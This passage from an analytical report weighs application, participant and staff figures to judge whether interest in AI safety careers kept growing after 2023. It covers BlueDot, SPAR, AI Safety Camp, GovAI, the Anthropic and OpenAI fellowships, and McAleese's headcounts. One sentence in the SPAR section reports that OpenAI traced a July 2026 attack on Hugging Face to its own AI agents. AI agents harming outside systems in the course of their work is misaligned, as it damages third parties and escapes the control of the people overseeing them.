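| March 2024 | 36% | 71% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 67% |

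The share of participants who submitted a project nearly tripled after February 2023. One would expect it to have fallen if the people who joined after the attention peak were less serious. But by June 2024 BlueDot had also made projects easier to finish by keeping people in the same discussion group, giving them templates and having them set weekly goals. The small drop in attendance may be due to an extra week that BlueDot added to the June course. There is therefore no sign in these figures that later participants cared less, though the changes to the course mean we can't conclude that they cared more.

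A rising completion rate could also partly reflect BlueDot's choice of participants. In March 2024, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5, and BlueDot already favored professionals.

### Local groups and other courses

BlueDot's totals leave out many people who study its material elsewhere. In 2024 it estimated that about 100 local groups, including ones at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, ran their own versions of its courses. If each group taught just 10 people a year, together they taught about as many as BlueDot did in 2023.

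Some of BlueDot's growth may have come at the expense of local courses. The essay complains that grantmakers and experienced organizers often discouraged people from starting a local course, on the grounds that newcomers could go to BlueDot. A student who takes BlueDot's course instead of one at their university adds to BlueDot's total without adding to the number of people interested in AI safety. Students also move in the other direction. For example, AI Safety Hungary's online course has accepted people who missed BlueDot's deadline or were rejected by BlueDot.

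No other introductory course seems to have published participant numbers for two years or more. AIS Collab, a volunteer project that helps local groups run courses, had reached a total of about 400 people by 2025, but the essay reporting this total gives no yearly breakdown. The Center for AI Safety ran a free online course from July to October 2024. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* describes nine weeks of teaching and a four-week project, at about five hours a week, but doesn't give the number of participants. The course required about as much work as BlueDot's long course did at the time, so yearly figures for it would be a useful check on BlueDot's growth.

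## SPAR, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and similar research programs

Some programs let newcomers try out research part time or for a few weeks, as a step between BlueDot's courses and a full-time fellowship such as MATS. The largest is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Its participants, called mentees, work remotely for three months, without a stipend, on a project led by an experienced researcher. AI Safety Camp also runs online for three months, but many of its project leaders are little known. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming skills that technical safety research needs.

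SPAR mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 60 to 250 hours in total. That is two to eight times as long as BlueDot's 30-hour technical course, but mentees don't have to quit a job or leave university to take part. Applicants to these programs therefore include people who are serious about AI safety but not yet ready to change careers.

### SPAR's applications since 2025

Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford originally organized SPAR, and SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* describes it as a program for students. Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people enter AI safety, took it over in late 2024, during its fifth round. Professionals can now also apply, and most projects don't require research experience. Kairos has run every round since spring 2025, so those rounds are easier to compare with each other than with the student-run ones.

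In the second half of 2026, Kairos reported 6,000 applications for SPAR's autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. The earlier figure must be for the spring 2026 round, because SPAR runs only twice a year.

SPAR's organizers have also cited a figure of 1,500 applicants, most likely for autumn 2025. Kairos reports 309 mentees for that round, which would imply an acceptance rate of 21 percent. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), written by an applicant who got in, puts the rate at around 18 percent, which would mean about 1,700 applicants.

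There is only an indirect estimate for spring 2025. In an autumn 2025 job advertisement, Kairos claimed to have doubled applications with every cohort it had run. If that holds for SPAR, about 750 people applied in spring 2025. The 1,500 can't be for that round, because SPAR would then have had about 3,000 applicants in autumn 2025 and accepted only 10 percent of them. But according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, even people who applied to just one or two projects that autumn had a 13 percent chance of getting in.

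| Round | Projects | Applications | Mentees | Applicants per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 46 | about 750 (implied) | | about 16 |
| Autumn 2025 | over 80 | about 1,500 (probable) | 309 | about 18 |
| Spring 2026 | over 130 | 2,400 | over 400 | about 18 |
| Autumn 2026 | | 6,000 | over 500 (expected) | |

Most of these totals seem to count people, not applications to single projects. The difference matters because SPAR encourages everyone to apply to several. Kairos' 2026 job advertisement *Head of SPAR* mentions over 2,000 applicants per round, which fits the 2,400. Kairos compared the 6,000 with the 2,400, so it presumably counted both the same way.

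Applications roughly tripled between the two spring rounds and quadrupled between the two autumn rounds. Both starting figures are uncertain, but the uncertainty is small compared with the growth. Even if autumn 2025 had 1,700 applicants, the number grew to three and a half times that in a year. The rise from 2,400 to 6,000 doesn't depend on any estimate, although it compares a spring round with an autumn one.

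### What the number of projects measures

SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* explains that a mentor proposes a research project, supervises it for 2 to 10 hours a week and gets help with the work in return. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and over 80 that autumn, including more than 30 on policy. This growth shows that more researchers were willing to supervise newcomers or that Kairos got better at finding them, but it could have happened without any increase in applicants.

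SPAR reported about 50 percent more projects for spring 2026 than for the previous autumn, and said it had not changed its standard for admitting mentors. But eleven of the projects were on biosecurity, which SPAR had not covered before. Without them, the rise would have been closer to 40 percent.

The number of applicants per project barely changed over these three rounds. As with mentors at MATS, new projects may have attracted more applicants, or more applicants may have attracted new projects, and the totals don't show how much each effect contributed.

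The number of applications per project also varies widely around the average. In autumn 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR says that well-known mentors and organizations usually attract more applicants, so ten projects from famous laboratories could draw more people than fifty from little-known researchers.

New projects can't explain most of the rise in applicants in autumn 2026. At 18 applicants per project, 6,000 applicants would require more than 330 projects. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 mentees, and earlier rounds had three or four mentees per project, so there were probably fewer than 200 projects.

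### The 6,000 applicants of autumn 2026

Kairos says many more of the applications now seem lower quality. High-quality applications also increased, but more slowly, so the two-and-a-half-fold rise in applications since spring overstates the growth in strong candidates.

The difference could be large. Suppose half of the 2,400 applications in spring were strong, but only a quarter of the 6,000 in autumn. Strong applications would then have risen by 25 percent, from 1,200 to 1,500. These shares are invented, and Kairos hasn't published real ones.

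The average quality of applications can fall because more people who are worried about AI want to help but have no relevant training. It can also fall because people apply to everything they can find or write their applications with a chatbot, and in those cases the extra applications are weak evidence of concern.

According to Kairos, many people say that a recent event triggered their interest, such as Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, or the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own AI agents. This is some of the most direct evidence in the recruitment record against habituation, because these people connect their interest to a specific jump in capability more than three years after ChatGPT. The evidence would be stronger if Kairos had counted the two answers separately, because the attack was closer to an accident than an ordinary model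 release. Applicants may also name a recent event because it makes a good answer on a form.

Kairos has also seen more people drop out of university to work on AI safety, or leave well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. Kairos mainly credits a stronger sense of urgency. The estimates cover only these participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR's case, and could also have fallen because employers had more money to hire people quickly.

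Kairos also grew, from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and it received $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The job advertised in autumn 2025 included outreach to mentors and mentees. Better outreach may explain some of SPAR's growth, but it alone seems unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in one year.

As at MATS, places grew much more slowly than applications. SPAR had about five applicants for each place in autumn 2025 and six in spring 2026. With 500 places, perhaps 25 percent more than in spring, it would have had 12 applicants for each place in autumn 2026.

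### Why AI Safety Camp nearly closed

On January 24, 2024, just after the attention peak, AI Safety Camp's organizers warned that the current edition might be the last. The camp was short of money but had as many applicants as before, so the warning doesn't show that interest was fading.

AI Safety Camp's organizers had considered whether competition from new programs might reduce applications. In their December 2023 fundraising case, they reported 229 applications to join a team for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024.

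Some of the camp's earlier grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The camp froze $255,000 in case it had to pay the money back. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. One of them left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000, but the donor had reserved it for participants' stipends.

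Replacing the money was difficult partly because some funders doubted the camp's projects. A comment under AI Safety Camp's January warning reproduces the reasoning of Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. He thought the project leaders were much weaker than in past years and was excited about only a small fraction of the teams. Another commenter argued that MATS had become more prestigious and that the best candidates would go there. Linsefors replied that MATS couldn't take everyone worth training, and that the camp was meant to reach people more selective programs missed.

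In his replies to potential donors, Ellen added that Open Philanthropy's grant programs didn't fit the camp and that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy had probably not helped. He believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he accepts only projects that aim to stop or restrict AI development. Linsefors, who thought safety was probably possible, selected most of the other projects. Funders could reasonably disagree about these matters, but none of them objected that too few people wanted to join.

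When the organizers published the warning, they had received one donation of €5,000 and had offers of $7,000 toward a minimum of $28,000. They had estimated that a bare version of the camp, with two organizers paid for four months and no stipends, would cost $58,000 and a normal one $313,000. They eventually raised about $103,000 for the tenth edition: $65,500 from donors on the charity crowdfunding site Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors, and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

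### What later editions drew

AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, in early 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects. The camp called this a 65 percent rise, which implies about 245 applications the year before. It had earlier reported 222, which would make the rise 82 percent. Late applications may explain the difference.

| Year | Applications to join a team | Projects | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
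| 2022 | 229 | | |
| 2023 | 219 | | 52 |
| 2024 | 222 | 26 | 130 |
| 2025 | 405 | 32 | |
| 2026 | | 27 | |

The number of participants in AI Safety Camp more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, while applications stayed the same. The 2023 figure of 52 is a commenter's count, and the organizers later gave a figure of 150 for 2024, which may include project leaders. By the table's figures, the camp accepted 24 percent of applicants in 2023 and 59 percent in 2024. In 2024 it let project leaders interview and choose their own teams, which removed much of the organizers' work and made room for more people. Participant numbers alone would therefore have suggested a surge in interest that does not appear in the applications.

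It is also surprising that the 2023 peak in attention had no visible effect on the number of applications to AI Safety Camp. People applied to the 2024 edition by January of that year, after GPT-4, both open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, yet there were slightly fewer applicants than in 2022. MATS applications, by contrast, rose about fivefold between the summers of 2022 and 2023. Some people who would once have chosen the camp may have gone to MATS or SPAR instead, and project-specific questions may have put others off. The camp's applications jumped a year later.

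New projects explain only a small part of that jump. The camp had about 9 applicants per project in 2024 and 13 in 2025. It also had no well-known mentors to attract people and could not afford stipends for everyone. The 2025 rise is therefore fairly good evidence that more people wanted to try safety research, although 405 is still a small number.

Funding remained short even as applications rose. In January 2025, a year after the first warning, Ellen appealed for funds again in Remmelt's *We don't want to post again* (2025). The organizers said $40,000 would pay for an eleventh edition with 25 projects, and $70,000 for one with 35. They attributed the shortage to generally tighter funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had told them it was overwhelmed by about 100 projects. Austin Chen, a donor, was puzzled that others weren't more eager to fund the camp, but he had doubts about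 the projects to stop or pause AI.

According to AI Safety Camp, its eleventh camp ran from January to April 2026. Its *11th edition* lists 27 public projects, five fewer than the year before but close to what the organizers had promised for $40,000. The drop probably reflects the camp's budget more than the number of people who wanted to lead or join a project.

By late January 2026, Ellen was raising money for another edition of AI Safety Camp. *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, the fundraising page, showed nothing raised toward a minimum of $20,000, with about six weeks left. In the same appeal, AI Safety Camp said more and more early-career professionals wanted to test whether they were suited to the field. Fundraisers have an incentive to say this, but it fits the previous year's rise.

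Kairos received its $50 million in the same year that AI Safety Camp was asking for $20,000. Both offered newcomers part-time online research, and both had seen applications rise. So whether such a program grows, shrinks or closes can depend mostly on what funders think of it.

### ARENA and short full-time programs

ARENA is about as selective as MATS. It received 571 applications for round 8.0 and made 30 offers, an acceptance rate of 5 percent. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished. Twelve held or were working toward a doctorate, and ARENA called this its most academically senior cohort so far. That could mean more highly trained people were applying, as the MATS data suggest for 2024 to 2025, or only that ARENA chose more of them. Many people wanted to take the course, but a single round can't show whether the number was growing.

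Several other programs are full-time but shorter than a typical job or degree. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and help with housing. ERA ran a ten-week funded fellowship in Cambridge from July to September 2026. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts accepted applicants into teams and then matches each team with a project, whereas SPAR applicants choose a project at the start. Apart Research holds weekend research competitions, which require much less commitment.

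Application totals from these programs would be hard to combine even with several years of data, because some applications take much more work than others. Yeedrag, who applied to seven programs, spent nine hours on SPAR but only three and a half on ERA, including both interviews. ERA was still far harder to get into, making offers to about 1 percent of applicants by yeedrag's estimate.

The effort of applying can also vary a lot within one program. Yeedrag applied to five SPAR projects, two of which asked no questions beyond the general form. Someone who applied only to projects like those could have finished much faster and would still count as a SPAR applicant.

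## Fellowships at AI companies and policy institutes

MATS and SPAR mostly train people for jobs at other organizations. AI companies and policy institutes also run fellowships, and they may later hire their own fellows. Most of these fellowships are new or have grown a lot since 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean interest in AI safety is growing.

A new fellowship mainly shows that an employer or funder decided to pay for places. Suppose a company opens 50 places and 2,000 people apply, all of whom had already applied to MATS. The field then has 50 more places but no more interested people. The company presumably expected to find enough good applicants, so its decision is some evidence of interest, though weak. Stronger evidence requires application figures, preferably for two years or more, and few of these programs publish any.

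### Anthropic's fellowship

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited applications by January 20, 2025 for a pilot fellowship to help engineers and scientists, especially those in mid-career, move into safety research. The pilot had 10 to 15 places. Fellows would work full time for six months from March, with funding and a mentor from the company, and Anthropic wanted each to be first or joint first author of a paper by the end. Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before the pilot, so the fellowship may partly have replaced informal arrangements of a similar size.

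The program grew quickly, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had hosted more than 200 fellows, about as many as MATS took in the summers of 2025 and 2026 together. The program now runs several four-month cohorts a year.

No applicant numbers for these cohorts appear to be public, so the growth shows that Anthropic wanted more fellows and could find them, but it doesn't show whether more people wanted to become fellows.

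In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80 percent of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40 percent had joined the company full time. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, at least five to seven of them joined, and each fellow accounts for 7 to 10 percentage points.

The later figures, which cover more cohorts, are lower. Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full time on safety. Recent fellows have had less time to finish a paper, and some may still have been in the program when Anthropic did the count, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that later fellows were weaker or less committed.

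If between 150 and 200 fellows had finished by then, roughly 50 to 70 of them joined Anthropic. That is a lot of new safety researchers for one company, but the number depends heavily on how many people Anthropic wanted to hire. In *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Rumage (2026) reported that between 25 and 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer. That wide range could reflect changes in the company's vacancies as easily as changes in the fellows.

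### When a safety fellowship covers more than safety

In May 2026 Business Today reported that Anthropic was widening the program for the cohort due to start in late September. Fellows would join one of five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results), or economics and policy.

The reinforcement learning and systems tracks suit engineers who want to train, test and debug large language models. These skills are useful for safety research, but just as useful for making models more capable, which is the main business of an AI company. The economics and policy track is harder to classify because it covers AI governance and early warning signs of future risks as well as AI's effects on the labor market, which few people would call safety work in the sense of preventing a loss of human control.

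From the late-September cohort on, counting every Anthropic fellow as someone entering AI safety would therefore be a mistake. If all five tracks were the same size, only 40 percent of a cohort would be in safety or security. The actual sizes don't appear to be public, and Anthropic's announcement page still calls the fellowship a program for AI safety research, so it would be easy to overcount.

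Earlier cohorts are less of a problem. Anthropic promised a wider range of research areas for the May and July 2026 rounds, but all within safety, so most of the 200 or so fellows probably came to do safety research of some kind.

The audience for the fellowship has also widened. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school recommended the January 2027 cohort to students about to graduate and listed the same five tracks (USC Viterbi, 2026). Some of these students will care a lot about AI risk, and others may mainly want a well-paid start at a famous company. Even if Anthropic published its applicant numbers, a rise from 2025 to 2027 would be hard to interpret without a count for each track.

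### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI opened applications for a similar program in spring 2026, with a deadline of May 3. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* says the program runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research.

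OpenAI's fellowship is closer to Anthropic's pilot than to Anthropic's current program, because all its priority areas relate to safety or misuse. They include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset, but gives fellows no access to its internal systems.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of places or applicants, and the first fellows don't finish until February 2027, so there are no outcomes yet to compare with Anthropic's. The fellowship does show that OpenAI was willing to pay outsiders to research safety more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Its reasons could have included recruitment and its public reputation.

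### GovAI's applications and places

Policy fellowships train people to work on the rules for AI, usually in government, at think tanks or in companies' policy teams. The best figures come from GovAI, a research institute founded in 2016 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. In its three-month Seasonal Fellowships, fellows do a supervised research project and attend seminars with experts. GovAI held them in Oxford until it moved to London in 2025, and added a round in Washington that autumn.

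GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) gives the number of fellows for 2022 and 2023. The application figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applications per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 12 | |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |
| 2026 | | about 100 (planned) | |

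The last column is approximate because people apply well before a fellowship starts. For example, applications for the round that began in January 2025 closed in August 2024. If GovAI counts applications by the date it received them, some of the 9,700 people in the 2024 row were competing for places in the 2025 row.

GovAI's annual report also gives two figures for the number of fellows in 2025: 74 from the director and 81 in the section on training. The director may have left out part-time fellows, since he describes the program as full-time. By either count, the number of places at least doubled in a year.

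As at MATS, the number of places depends more on money and supervisors than on demand. GovAI said in early 2024 that a larger program would probably need more outside supervisors. By the end of that year, it had enough supervisors, including former fellows, to plan for more than 60 fellows in 2025.

GovAI planned to take around 100 fellows in three rounds in 2026. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 of them, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents another 16. The UK summer round would have needed about 48 fellows to reach the target.

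About 60 percent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The others are mostly studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields. GovAI counts technical AI safety among those other fields, so the share who work on AI risk of any kind should be somewhat higher. At the 60 percent rate, about 22 of the 36 fellows of 2024 would have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later.

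The fellowship did not necessarily cause all of these careers. In a 2024 survey of alumni, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had sped up their career by one year. Taken literally, this suggests that many alumni would have reached a similar job later without it.

### A fourteenfold rise in one year

Applications to GovAI rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, the largest jump in any of the recruitment series. Its director reported more than hundredfold growth over three years, which implies fewer than a hundred applications in 2021. Applications therefore grew at least about sevenfold between 2021 and 2023, then more than fourteenfold in the year after attention peaked.

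The number of people seriously interested in AI governance probably did not grow as fast as GovAI's applications. MATS applications rose by 157 percent between the summers of 2023 and 2024. At that rate, GovAI would have received about 1,700 applications, so something other than growth in serious interest must explain the other 8,000.

Wider advertising could explain the jump. In August 2024, Opportunities for Youth (2024), a website that lists scholarships, internships and similar openings for young people around the world, posted the call for GovAI's next winter round. According to the listing, fellows would receive a £9,000 stipend and travel support, and people from all disciplines were welcome. Someone who had thought little about AI before could have seen it and applied. But one listing doesn't prove that such websites caused the jump, and GovAI may also have appeared on them in 2023.

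Applicants first sent in a written submission, and only those who got further took a remote work test and had an interview. If the total includes everyone who sent in a submission, the number of strong applicants probably grew much more slowly than the total, as with SPAR in autumn 2026.

If only one in ten of the 2024 applicants was seriously interested, that would still be 970 people, 45 percent more than everyone who applied in 2023. The share would have to be below 7 percent for the number of serious applicants to have fallen, even if all 670 applicants in 2023 were serious.

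GovAI also noticed more applicants in the middle or late stages of their careers who wanted to move into AI governance from related fields. They usually give up more than students do to take a three-month fellowship, so their applications are better evidence of real interest. GovAI didn't publish how many there were. They may have been responding to growth in AI governance jobs, which GovAI had already noticed in 2023, rather than to any new worry about AI.

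### Policy work after the change of government in Washington

In 2025 the US government became much less receptive to AI safety, which tested interest in policy work. On January 20, his first day in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had told federal agencies to study and manage a wide range of risks from AI. In June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People hoping to work on AI safety in the federal government had reason to expect fewer jobs.

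This does not appear to have put people off applying to GovAI, which received 18,000 applications in 2025, 86 percent more than the year before. However, GovAI ran three rounds in 2025 instead of two, so the average per round rose by only 24 percent, from 4,850 to 6,000.

The third round was the new one in Washington, and GovAI doesn't break down applications by city. If the two UK rounds drew 9,700 applications in total, as the two rounds did in 2024, the Washington round drew about 8,300. If the Washington round drew only a few hundred, applications to the UK rounds must have grown by about 80 percent. Applications for AI policy fellowships grew in either case, but the figures would show strong interest in US policy only in the first.

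GovAI itself kept recruiting fellows for Washington. In the call for the first round (*DC Fellowship 2025/26*), it asked applicants whether they preferred autumn 2025 or winter 2026. It was recruiting for a second round by March 2026 (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026*) and for a third by July (*DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). Both later calls emphasize bipartisan engagement, which suggests that GovAI was preparing fellows to work with either party.

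The Washington rounds have been small. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) presents 13 projects, so the first round probably had about 13 fellows, compared with 16 in the second. GovAI's report on 2024 already included plans for a Washington fellowship. The fellowship's return for a second round shows that GovAI and its funders still thought US policy careers were worth supporting, but not how many Americans wanted one.

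People can also be interested in AI policy without being interested in safety. In 2025 GovAI's work on the United States included export promotion, measuring AI's effects on jobs, and whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates. It also worked on bioterrorism and AI companies' safety policies, but someone could apply because of the economic questions alone. If the change of government shifted applicants' interest from safety toward competitiveness and jobs, total applications could keep rising while interest in safety policy fell. GovAI's figures don't divide applicants by topic, so they can't rule this out.

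### Horizon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The Horizon Fellowship would be a more direct test. It places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, the call for the 2025 cohort, describes ten weeks of part-time training and limits the program to US citizens, permanent residents and foreign students with temporary permission to work.

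Applications for Horizon's 2025 cohort closed on August 30, 2024, while Biden was still president, and applications for the 2026 cohort closed on August 28, 2025, seven months after Trump took office. The two rounds recruited at the same time of year for the same kinds of jobs, so a large drop between them would be good evidence that the new government discouraged applicants. Horizon doesn't appear to have published the number of applicants for either round, and those numbers would include some people who applied to work on biotechnology rather than AI.

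Horizon continued its fellowship. By summer 2025 it had more than 85 fellows and alumni, and a year later it was recruiting again. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) still lists federal agencies among the possible hosts for the 2027 cohort. Horizon must therefore have expected some agencies to want fellows, although they may want them for a different kind of AI work than in 2024.

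The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the risks and national security effects of advanced AI, runs a three-month fellowship. Fellows spend the first two weeks in Washington, then work remotely or from an office in Washington or London. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 places, with stipends of $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. More than half of the previous cohort chose to extend their fellowship by 4 to 12 weeks, and IAPS could pay for the extensions.

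IAPS publishes lists of its past fellows but doesn't appear to publish how many people applied.

Both institutes have also begun to recruit people who don't want to do research. IAPS has an applied track for people from government, operations, event organizing or grantmaking. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is open to people with experience in communications, fundraising and similar work, because organizations in the field were short of such staff. GovAI has not yet published its application total for 2026, but part of any increase may come from people who had no suitable fellowship to apply for in 2025.

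Adding up the places at all these programs would overstate the number of newcomers, because some people take more than one fellowship. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded BlueDot Impact, was a GovAI fellow before he became an IAPS fellow in 2024. Severin Field completed MATS before he went to IAPS. Conor McGlynn appears in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* and among GovAI's UK fellows of winter 2026.

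## People who took up safety work: headcounts, new organizations and alumni

The fullest public count of people working in AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 his estimate had risen to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

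By McAleese's two counts, technical staff grew by 26 percent a year over those three years, non-technical staff by 71 percent, and the whole field by 40 percent. The real rates could be quite different, because he changed both his list of organizations and his method between counts.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he used the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research to make an intuitive guess at how many full-time equivalents worked on safety.

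To fill in earlier years, he assumed that every organization had always been its present size. Google DeepMind began in 2010 and has 30 technical safety staff in his table, so his graph shows 30 there in 2010. He then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, which gave a growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff.

That rate can't reveal a slowdown after 2023, because an exponential curve has the same percentage growth every year and two weak years at the end of fifteen would barely change it. The staff numbers are a bigger problem. In 2022 McAleese put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 15, and in 2025 at 40. His method counts all 25 additional people as if they had been there since 2021, when Anthropic began. The curve would look the same whether Anthropic hired them all in 2023 or in 2025.

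The same method, applied year by year to the organizations in his technical table, gives these totals:

| End of year | Technical FTEs | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 264 | |
| 2022 | 386 | 46% |
| 2023 | 522 | 35% |
| 2024 | 580 | 11% |
| 2025, to September | 604 | 4% |

The method would produce a sharp slowdown like the one just after the attention peak even if the field had grown at a steady rate, because it dates all of an organization's hiring to the year the organization began. An organization that began in 2021 has had four years to hire, while one that began in 2024 is still small. So neither these totals nor the 21 percent can show whether growth slowed.

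McAleese found that a straight line fitted the number of non-technical staff well, and reported growth of roughly 30 percent a year. If the same number of people is added each year, percentage growth falls over time, so the 30 percent can only be an average.

### What changed between the two counts

The 2022 and 2025 counts don't depend on guesses about past years, but they cover different organizations. The next table sorts the people in both counts by whether McAleese named their employer in 2022. His unrounded 2022 totals were 277 technical and 86 non-technical people. The non-technical total for 2025 is 489, slightly below the 500 in his summary, because his published table leaves out a few organizations.

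| Employer | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the 2022 count | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Existed by 2022 but not named then | | 143 | | 128 |
| Began after 2022 | | 238 | | 195 |
| Independent researchers and others | 80 | | 10 | |
| Total | 277 | 604 | 86 | 489 |

The 143 technical staff in the second row work at places such as Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which McAleese hadn't listed in 2022. Many of these staff were presumably already doing safety research then. If all of them were, and none was counted among the 80 "others", the technical field had about 420 people in 2022 and has grown by 13 percent a year, half the rate the rounded totals imply.

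The comparison also understates growth in one way, because the 2025 table leaves out groups that the 2022 count included. The 80 "others" in 2022 included independent researchers, graduate students and people in training programs, whereas the 2025 table has only a couple of independent researchers. Adding the rest would raise the growth rate again, but nobody seems to have counted them since.

The growth in technical staff came almost entirely from new employers. Headcount at the 21 technical organizations McAleese named in 2022 rose only 13 percent in three years, partly because several had closed or dropped off his list. Headcount at the 12 non-technical organizations more than doubled, with GovAI growing from 10 people to 40. Some of that increase depends on what counts as safety work. McAleese raised his count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute,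 from 4 to 25, and an employee commented that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he could lower the figure.

In 2022, before ChatGPT, he also forecast that the technical workforce would reach 484 people in 2025. He counted 604, but the 143 people at organizations he had previously missed are more than enough to explain the difference, so it need not reflect the alarm of 2023.

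One of his figures doesn't depend on a list of organizations. The number of researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. Anyone can add the tag, and many who do may study topics such as privacy or copyright, so the increase is better evidence that the subject became popular than that more people work on preventing disasters.

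### Objections to the count

Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought McAleese's estimates for the early years were too high. One who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on catastrophic risk from AI that year, while McAleese's graph showed about 50. McAleese agreed, and said the error came from assuming that organizations never change size. He suggested assuming instead that each one started with one person and grew steadily, as he had done in 2022, though this would be inaccurate for any organization that grew quickly and then stopped.

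Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his estimates for past years upward. His 2022 graph showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the new one shows more than 100. The reader inferred that he was probably still missing many people and that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his method, and only the added organizations are a sign of undercounting. Even so, the 143 people above equal about half of his 2022 total, which fits the low end of the reader's range. If he missed people at the same rate in 2025, there were about 900 technical staff rather than 600.

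Several readers thought McAleese's estimates for the AI companies were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese had estimated the size of company teams from their research agendas and papers. He conceded that his estimates might be out of date for fast-growing companies, and that he had left out staff who work on safety only some of the time.

MATS's own figures suggest the readers were right. In autumn 2025 MATS reported that more than 200 of its alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. McAleese's table lists 195 technical staff at the seven named employers other than RAND, which it omits. For both figures to be right, almost every technical safety researcher at those seven would have to be a MATS alumnus, unless RAND and the unnamed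 organizations employ a large share of the 200.

A university researcher objected that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations. The researcher said this left out many academics who work on the same problems under other labels, and that McAleese had also missed most research institutes in China. McAleese agreed that his total was only a proxy for the size of the field.

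If he missed the same share of the field each year, the growth rate would come out the same. But AI companies have hired quickly, so the share he missed may well have grown since 2022, in which case the field grew faster than his totals suggest.

### New organizations by year

People who start an organization usually give up a job or a degree for it and have to persuade somebody to pay, so new organizations are a sign of strong interest. They also have a starting date, which makes them more useful than staff totals for looking at single years. These are the numbers of organizations in McAleese's two tables by the year they began:

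| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Both, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The last column counts an organization once if it appears in both tables. It also leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was founded in 2000 but appears under 2024 because it switched from technical research to advocacy.

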